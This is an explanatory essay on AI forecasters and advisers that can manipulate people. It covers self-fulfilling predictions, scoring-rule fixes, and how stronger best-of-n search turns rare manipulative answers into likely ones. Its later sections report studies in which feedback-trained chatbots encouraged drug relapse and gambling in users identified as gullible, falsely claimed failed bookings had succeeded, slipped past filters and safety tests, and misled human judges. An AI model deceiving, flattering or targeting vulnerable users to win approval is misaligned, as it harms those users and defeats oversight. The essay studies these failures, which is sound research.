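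Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and varied family, then with probability one no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and performatively optimal. A tiny misreport away from an honest forecast incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. But the same misreport usually shifts the event's predictability by an amount proportional to the misreport's size. Honesty can be best only if that shift is zero, for instance because the reaction is flat at that point.

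How big the lie gets depends on the reaction's slope, meaning how far the actual probability moves for each point of change in the announced one. For a yes-or-no question, let G(p) be the expected score for honestly announcing p. Setting the derivative of the oracle's score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

Under the quadratic rule the last fraction is p − ½, so the error is the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. A simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example illustrates this. The chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5), where p is the announced chance. The honest forecast is 76.7%, because announcing it makes the actual chance 76.7%. A forecast of 90% gets a better expected score under the quadratic rule, but it makes the actual chance 80%. The error of ten points is the slope of 0.25 times the 40 points between the forecast and 50%.

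The error can therefore never exceed half the greatest slope under the quadratic rule, or about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic rule. An oracle with little influence on events has little incentive to misreport them. This is reassuring for a forecast that few people read, but not for a trusted oracle that governments or investors consult.

### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can make the oracle's error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is small enough everywhere. For example, if G(p) = e^(100p), then G′/G″ is 1/100 everywhere. If the slope is at most 1, meaning that a one-point change in the announced probability moves the actual probability by at most one point, the oracle's error is at most one percentage point.

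The drawback of this rule is that it penalises the same small misreport about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert would have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half, and that an AI trained this way might predict much worse near one half. They also prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

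The rule also gives the oracle preferences about the world. It rewards high probabilities most, so in the bank example the oracle would announce close to 90%. The forecast would be nearly honest, but a run would very probably follow. With a mirror-image rule, G(p) = e^(−100p), the oracle would announce close to 10% instead. A designer who knows in advance which outcome is better can choose the rule that favours it, but that knowledge is far from guaranteed for questions about complicated policies.

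With three or more outcomes, even this partial remedy fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for three outcomes no proper scoring rule can push the worst-case error below some level, and that for weak influence this level is proportional to the slope. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, and the honest score G is the height of a surface above it. They show that some contour line on this surface has a nearly straight stretch, along which the oracle can move its report sideways with only a small penalty. They then construct a reaction in which this sideways move pushes the actual probabilities uphill, towards a higher score. The construction doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, which has no sideways direction.

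The proven lower bound on the error is low, about 1.3% of the slope when the slope is small, so it shows that no rule works perfectly without further knowledge of f, but not that the unavoidable error is large. The paper's simulations give a better idea of ordinary errors under the quadratic rule. They covered 1,000 random linear reactions for questions with five outcomes, of which 52 were dropped because the computation took over two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.100, roughly the result of overstating one outcome and understating another by seven percentage points each. In a quarter of the runs, the distance exceeded 0.138. Real readers may not react linearly or at random, so these figures show only that sizeable errors don't require a specially built reaction.

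### Scoring the error alone, and making oracles compete

Since the trouble comes from the predictability term, one could try to remove it from the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its error does reward correct forecasts, as long as a correct forecast exists. For a yes-or-no event that occurs in a fraction r of n trials after the forecast p, their estimate is

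(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for the randomness of the trials, so an event's unpredictability no longer counts against the forecaster. The method needs at least two trials under the same forecast. A hospital that gives thousands of patients a risk score has enough trials, but a newspaper sees only once whether a particular bank survives the week. All three honest forecasts in the bank example would also have the same expected error of zero, so this scoring method gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the one under which the bank survives.

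Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, one for each action the user might take. If a forecast can affect the outcome only through the user's action, then the forecast for a given action can't change its own accuracy. But the oracle can still influence which action the user picks. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Suppose these options are launching a product in spring and launching it in autumn. If the oracle reports these chances truthfully, the user launches in spring, and the oracle's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If it instead lowers just the spring forecast, to 20%, the user chooses autumn and the expected score rises to 0.625. The false forecast is never tested because the spring launch doesn't happen.

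In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes removing this incentive by having two or more oracles compete. Each earns its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Steering the user towards a more predictable option raises every oracle's score, so an oracle gains nothing by steering, but it can still gain by being more accurate than its rivals. Hudson proves that, with suitable rules for combining the forecasts, the user ends up with the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every oracle is honest about that option.

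Hudson also trained small models in a toy setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the simulated user took, but their accuracy over all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The user's benefit levelled off, whereas with competition it kept growing. The proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities and treats the others' forecasts as given. Neither assumption is safe for powerful systems, particularly for copies of one model that might coordinate.

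### Why stable predictions behave better

An oracle could also choose its forecast while treating the state of the world as given. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if no other prediction would have done better on the data that it produced. In the notation above, p* is stable if

p* = argmax S(p, f(p*)), with p ranging over all announcements.

Performative stability differs from performative optimality in that f(p*) is held fixed while p varies. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score to the prediction that matches a given probability, so the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points, where f(p*) = p*. These predictions are honest, and the oracle doesn't reach them by comparing how predictable different futures would be.

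Repeated retraining can find such predictions. Suppose the newspaper announces 50%, learns that the actual chance was 47.6%, announces that next, and so on. The next forecasts are 44.6% and 41.0%, and they eventually settle at 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, they climb to 90% instead. A forecast of 60% would also match the actual chance, but any small deviation from it grows. The final forecast depends on the first one and on how readers react. No step favours a run just because it would be easy to predict.

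Ordinary training roughly works by comparing a forecast with what happened and adjusting the forecast towards it, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. This makes a model less likely to choose forecasts for their effect on the outcome, but Hudson lists several ways that could still happen. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select among whole models by their results, a process that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied in 2020 using population-based training. A model trained only on historical data might also begin to exploit its influence once it has some.

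Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model when the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond only weakly to the model, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat an example in which an event is certain to happen if its forecast probability is at most one half and never happens if the forecast is higher. No forecast is right, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that a learner can always reach a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among the models it produced during training, if it used a "no-regret" algorithm, which is one that does almost as well overall as the best single model in hindsight. In their example, this could mean choosing at random between forecasts just above and just below one half. This guarantee is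 much weaker than honesty, because each forecast is badly wrong about the outcome it causes, even though no single forecast would have done much better on the resulting data.

Even correct predictions can be unhelpful. Perdomo proved that a learner can efficiently find calibrated predictions however people respond to them, but also that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. For example, a school might forecast an even chance of graduating for every pupil, and the forecast itself might make this true. A company that wants accuracy therefore has a reason to go beyond stability, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) recommends minimising performative risk directly, with a learner that anticipates the effects of its predictions. But an oracle that did this would again have an incentive to predict a bank run when the prediction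 would cause one.

### Choosing among several honest answers

An oracle restricted to fixed points still has to choose among them. In the bank example, it can honestly announce 10% or 90%, and its choice largely determines whether depositors lose their money. If it chooses by score, it will never pick a fixed point that lies between others, such as 60%, because the score for an honest prediction is highest at the extremes. If it uses some other standard, that standard will influence events in a way that is hidden.

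Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, which is why people ask for them. He tries to stop the oracle from choosing between forecasts that would each come true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Any of 10%, 80% or 90% would become correct if announced, though 80% only precariously. Heitzig rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the founder will read it. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion.

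Telling the oracle to report the smallest set C that contains the probability resulting from announcing C does not determine a unique answer. The sets {10%} and {90%} both qualify and no smaller set does, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, which is the decision it was supposed to avoid.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who hears a set may narrow it down and act on part of it, so he requires the answer to survive every narrowing. Write f(C) for the probability of success if the oracle announces C, and let

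F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

which collects the results of announcing every possible part of C. A set is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. It then contains every probability that some reading of it would bring about, and no others. The empty set counts as a part of every set, and f(∅) is the baseline, the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It needs only one property of F, that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). The proof is short:

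1. Take all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, the whole range from 0 to 100%. Let M be what all of them have in common.
2. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and hence inside C. Since this holds for every C on the list, F(M) lies inside M.
3. Applying F once more, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is itself on the list, and M lies inside it.
4. M and F(M) each lie inside the other, so they are equal.

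Every strongly self-consistent set is on the list, so M is the smallest of them. M contains the baseline, so it isn't empty. If the announcement has no effect, M contains only one number, the ordinary forecast.

In the startup example, suppose the founder has a 40% chance if the oracle stays silent. Announcing 40% would lower her chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%. If investors treat a range like its midpoint, and Heitzig's rule allows only unbroken intervals as answers, the oracle reports "10% to 40%". He proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the answer always runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting there and asking repeatedly. The founder learns her baseline chance and whether a forecast would raise or lower it.

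She also learns less than she would from a single number, and the answer can be misleading as well as vague. In Heitzig's own version of the example, an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 40%. If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest set is then everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that. It leaves out 80% and 90%, so she would never hear that an optimistic forecast could have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-fulfilling number, but here it reports "10% to 90%", which is too wide to tell her much.

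The more serious drawback is that somebody has to estimate f, including for sets the oracle never announces. Only the estimate for the announced set can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Small errors in the estimates can greatly change what the oracle reports. Suppose the oracle uses the interval rule in the bank example, and readers respond to a range as they would to its midpoint. If a run is 59% likely when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle reports "10% to 59%". If it is 61% likely, the oracle reports "61% to 90%".

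In Heitzig's design, one network estimates f, and a separate search program computes the set from those estimates. He requires that training never reward the network for the search's result. Without this requirement, a network rewarded for predictable outcomes could still determine the bank's future by shifting its estimate of the baseline by two points.

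## Why a stronger search makes manipulation more likely

The five premises don't cover how hard the oracle searches. A manipulative answer that would win the comparison does no harm if the oracle never generates it, so the same flawed objective can be harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a strong one.

### One manipulative answer in 10,000

Take the café owner again, whose oracle scores answers partly by the rating she will give. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the answers it might write is manipulative, and that these rare answers outscore every honest one. The oracle uses best-of-n selection. It draws n answers independently from its base distribution, the spread of answers it would give without any selection, and shows her the one with the highest score. She sees a manipulative answer whenever the n candidates include at least one, which has probability

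1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| Candidates (n) | Bits of selection | Chance of a manipulative answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 99.995% |

The objective and the base distribution are the same in every row. From the first row to the last, about 13 extra bits of selection turn manipulation from a rare accident into a near certainty.

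Most of the change comes around n = 10,000, which is one divided by the share of manipulative answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If a scoring method goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of answers, the fault hardly affects best-of-n selection until n approaches 1/δ. Ordinary testing is therefore likely to miss the fault. A developer who reads 100 random answers has a 1% chance of seeing a manipulative one, and good results with 1,000 candidates don't guarantee good results with 100,000.

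### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Ratings may be a decent guide to the quality of ordinary answers but a bad guide once answers are selected for high ratings.

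An appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for acceptability, that gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. That answer makes up only 2% of the base distribution, and in a random sample scores still correlate with acceptability. But the highest-scoring of 10 candidates is the worst answer 18% of the time, and with 100 candidates this rises to 87%.

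The optimiser's curse is a milder effect that requires only random error. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the standard illustration. Three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 1,000 options, the expected disappointment is about 3.2. It grows slowly with the number of options, n, and never exceeds √(2 ln n), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

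When options differ in real value, part of the winner's lead is genuine. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winner's score overstates its true value, leaving aside any error common to all candidates, by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, and h² is the fraction of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If h² is one half, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates measures about 3.2σ above average, but only 1.6σ of that is real. The gap between the measured and real improvement grows with n, but so does the real improvement, so a stronger search still helps.

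The usual remedy is to shrink every estimate towards the average before deciding. If all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the expected value of the winner without changing which option wins. An oracle that shrank its predicted ratings would therefore still give the café owner the flattering answer. To rank that answer lower, it would have to treat the scores of manipulative answers as less reliable than other scores, which would require it to recognise manipulation.

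### How large the gain from manipulation has to be

The 1-in-10,000 example relied on the strong assumption that manipulative answers beat every honest one. Suppose instead that the scores of honest answers follow a bell curve, and manipulative answers follow the same curve shifted upwards by some gain. The best of 100,000 candidates is then manipulative 57% of the time if the gain is three standard deviations, 10% of the time if it is two, and only 0.5% of the time if it is one. With so many honest candidates, some score high enough to beat most of the manipulative ones. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, report a similar pattern for random errors, where the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

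If manipulation adds less to an answer's score, it takes more selection before the top-scoring answer is likely to be manipulative. This still happens eventually, because even a modest shift in a bell curve greatly multiplies the odds of a score far out in the tail. With a gain of one standard deviation, the top answer has an even chance of being manipulative at roughly 70 bits of selection. Nobody can apply that much selection by generating answers one at a time, but training and guided search may not face the same limit, because they move towards high scores step by step.

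Some errors don't change which option the search picks. If the café owner adds two points to every rating out of politeness, the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n makes the same choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a constant added to the true score.

How often large errors occur matters more than the average size of the errors. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With bell-curve errors, true quality keeps improving as n grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, it levels off. If they are much more common, as in the heavy-tailed distributions that statisticians use to model financial crashes, true quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because an extreme score then mostly reflects a large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes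 a worse case, in which further optimisation reduces the true value.

Selection can also do worse than chance when the rating errors are largest for the worst answers, even if those errors follow a bell curve. This case is arguably the closest match to manipulation, because a bad answer may get a terrible rating or an excellent one depending on how well it manipulates the reader.

### Measured declines in true quality

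When continued selection lowers true quality, researchers call it overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, selected answers by the smaller models' scores, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

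The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the base distribution, and α and β depend on the scoring model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scoring models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

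This experiment could not detect manipulation of the rater. The gold model was right by definition, so any answer it scored highly would have counted as good, even a manipulative one. The decline came from differences between the gold model and the models trained to imitate it, whereas manipulation of a user exploits errors in the user's judgement. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a scoring model strategically, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

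Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 candidates per question to find out how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. They trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model, they also prove that no method can gain more than

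σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted distance from the base distribution (d² in the earlier notation), and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. Doubling the useful amount of selection therefore takes roughly the square of the original amount of feedback.

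*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as the search gets stronger: it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In one of the paper's experiments, the proxy was accurate except among its highest-scoring answers, where it gave higher scores to worse answers. True quality rose and then fell as n, the number of candidates, increased. Even when only the top 5% of answers were misscored in this way, a gentler selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 candidates onwards.

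Gui and colleagues found that such faults were uncommon in public data on 13 scoring models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing programs. In the worst of them, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These results are reassuring about common faults, but choosing from 32 candidates is only five bits of selection, far too few to reveal a fault that affects 1 answer in 10,000.

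Training can also exploit a proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A client who mistook jargon for competence would reward a legal oracle in much the same way.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about selecting replies for their effect on people. The study trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At each turn of a conversation, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open models from the Llama family, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Choosing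 the best of 12 replies applies only about 3.6 bits of selection per turn, so even weak selection on readers' reactions measurably reduced accuracy.

The same method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their replies were similar and left less to select from. The falsehoods may also have been a by-product, since a model that the researchers told to invent facts made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better.

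### Capability improves honest answers too

In the 1-in-10,000 example, only the number of candidates changed. A more capable oracle also has a different base distribution. Its better knowledge of the world improves its honest answers, but its better model of the user makes manipulative answers more common among the candidates, or more effective. If the share of manipulative answers rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the best of 1,000 candidates is manipulative rises from 9.5% to 63%. If honest answers improve until the best of them beats every manipulative one, the chance drops to zero.

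The facts limit how attractive an honest answer can be. The café owner's second branch would not be profitable at current rents, and an honest oracle can't tell her otherwise. But a more capable oracle might find true good news that a weaker one would miss, such as a cheaper street nearby. Whether a stronger search increases the appeal of manipulative answers faster than that of honest ones is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between subjects.

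Gao and colleagues tested this with answer-writing models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to show a trend. The gold score peaked after nearly the same amount of selection for both. The larger model wrote better answers but did not exploit the scoring model any more than the smaller one did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story they could not read, with help from an AI adviser that had read it. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive by best-of-n selection, choosing the argument that a model estimated the judge would find most convincing. Advisers with the wrong answer gained more from this than advisers with the right one, and the AI judges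 became less accurate.

Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% when two advisers argued for opposite answers. The single adviser was useful even though it was wrong half the time, but selecting it more strongly for persuasiveness made it less useful. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judges more accurate. An ordinary oracle is in the position of the single adviser.

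Other experiments suggest that an AI that is good at persuading people of the truth is also good at persuading them of falsehoods. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised quiz-takers' accuracy more than paid human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that arguing for the truth gave an AI an advantage only when people were already confident of their own answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives mixed evidence, since models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality.

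Developers' training goals seem to matter more than model size. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But they also compared two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, and found that the newer one moved opinions 3.5 points more, while the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

The outcome also depends on how much information the objective contains about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves in a simplified model that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a flawed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of this information. It also proves that, with even a little information, there is some objective under which a suitably limited optimiser improves on the status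 quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. One way to limit an optimiser is to make it a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of answers instead of taking the best one.

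## Language models that learn to find and exploit vulnerable users

If the arguments so far are right, a system trained on people's reactions will sometimes learn to manipulate those people. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by training language models on simulated approval, sales and votes, and by giving already trained models goals that users can't see.

Some of this work shows only that an incentive to manipulate exists. In other experiments, training made manipulative replies more common, which shows a learned habit. Deliberate planning would mean the model predicts how a person or a grader will react and picks its reply for that reason. Planning is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because a habit can produce the same words.

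### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies like these ratings because they cost nothing and track customer satisfaction. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and other language models simulated the users.

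Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot holds a batch of short conversations, each starting from a different situation.
2. The simulated user rates every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.

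The researchers repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. Keeping one in 16 conversations applies four bits of selection per round. Nobody instructed the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and it could find better-rated replies only by writing them by chance.

In therapy talk, one of the four conversation settings, users describe a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and reward the chatbot for supporting the urge, which it learned to do. In one sample, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praises the plan, says she is only borrowing, and advises her on how to keep anyone from noticing.

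In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket with a tool that always returns an error. Users can't see the error, and they give poor ratings to a chatbot that admits it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or cast doubt on the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York.

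Users who ask for advice on what to do are undecided about something risky, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. In this simulation the risky choice turns out pleasantly, and that good experience can raise later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

The last setting consists of political questions whose wording reveals the user's opinion. The original model already agreed with users fairly often. Training made it agree strongly, even with the most extreme views.

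Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also got similar results when they replaced KTO with another training algorithm, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Two users in a hundred

Every simulated user in those experiments rewarded bad behaviour, but many real people who ask for help with an addiction would rate honest advice highly. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest, who did not. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, similar to the notes that commercial assistants keep from earlier conversations. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

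Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice.

A short calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Let v be the share of users who are gameable, g the rating gained by encouraging one of them, and l the rating lost by encouraging anyone else. If the chatbot encourages a fraction h of gameable users and a fraction f of the others, its average rating changes by

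vhg − (1 − v)fl.

Suppose that v is 2% and that g and l are equal. A chatbot that can't tell users apart has h equal to f, so it loses 49 times as much from encouragement as it gains. But if it can identify gameable users well enough that h is more than 49 times f, it gains more than it loses. Being rare therefore protects vulnerable users only while the system can't identify them. Once it can, their rarity makes the problem harder to notice, because the other 98% of users see nothing wrong.

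Williams and colleagues also tested which clues the chatbot needs, this time with half the users gameable. One version had no profiles, and the opening messages revealed little about the users. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the two groups after one message but did so easily after two. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned this arbitrary signal faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful.

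In a third version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. By the formula above, targeting users this inaccurately would lower the average rating if only 2% of users were gameable and g equalled l. To raise its average rating by targeting such a small group, a chatbot would therefore need good information about each user, which an assistant with a memory is likely to have.

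Paid raters are harder to target than ordinary users, who reveal their worries, habits and weaknesses in the conversation they are rating. A model trained with paid raters usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model still gave therapy users harmful encouragement. The added examples did improve its scores on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

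They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The reviewer often let this pass, although it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Training favoured the form of manipulation that the safeguard missed, which is the risk described in the discussion of premise 5.

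In therapy talk and political questions, the reviewer recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, apparently by generalising from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

The researchers then ran two public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and one for toxic language. Many of the manipulative models scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. General test questions don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour, so a model that manipulates only certain people can pass them.

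Checking the model's replies to conversations like those used in training works better. AI judges could identify the overt harm in the therapy-talk and politics settings this way, but they often missed the subtler steering in the other two. An outside tester without the training conversations can't make this check.

### Did the model plan it?

Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy chatbot a private scratchpad to write in before replying, to see how it explained its behaviour. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take a little to get through his shifts. His profile said he treated the chatbot's word as absolute truth. The chatbot wrote in the scratchpad that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take some. When the researchers changed his profile to show that he was willing to examine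 his addiction, the chatbot warned him about relapse and suggested other ways to cope.

Most of the scratchpads defended harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Training had rewarded the advice, and the model's written reasons changed to fit it, even though the model had not used a scratchpad during training.

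These notes are weak evidence of planning, though they resemble it. The instructions told the chatbot to keep questioning its motives until it reached their "root", which may have led it to invent some. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. The experiments clearly show an incentive and a learned habit that depends on the type of user, but they don't show whether the model predicted the rating and chose its words accordingly.

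All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made their feedback gameable. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The main experiments covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. When the researchers tried as many as ten, training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

The number of real users who are gameable is therefore important but unknown. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit posts about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies. This makes it more plausible that a minority of users are gameable, but Reddit posts can't establish how large that minority is, and users who want comfort may not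 reward a model for encouraging them to relapse.

### Real judges and a disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained in a standard way would mislead real people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Human raters were too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. The story model earned rewards from scoring models built from earlier human judgements, and the programming model earned them for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

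The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the story answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. They paid more for correct judgements. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of their work more often and accepted many more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
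| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, earlier judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on a few tests of their own. In one case, its faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's faulty program passed 58% of the full set, but was easier to catch because the code was more readable.

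Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disputed the explanation. Carroll had also worked on the thumbs-up experiments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or fragments of text, but the code cut them off after 482. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The scoring models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

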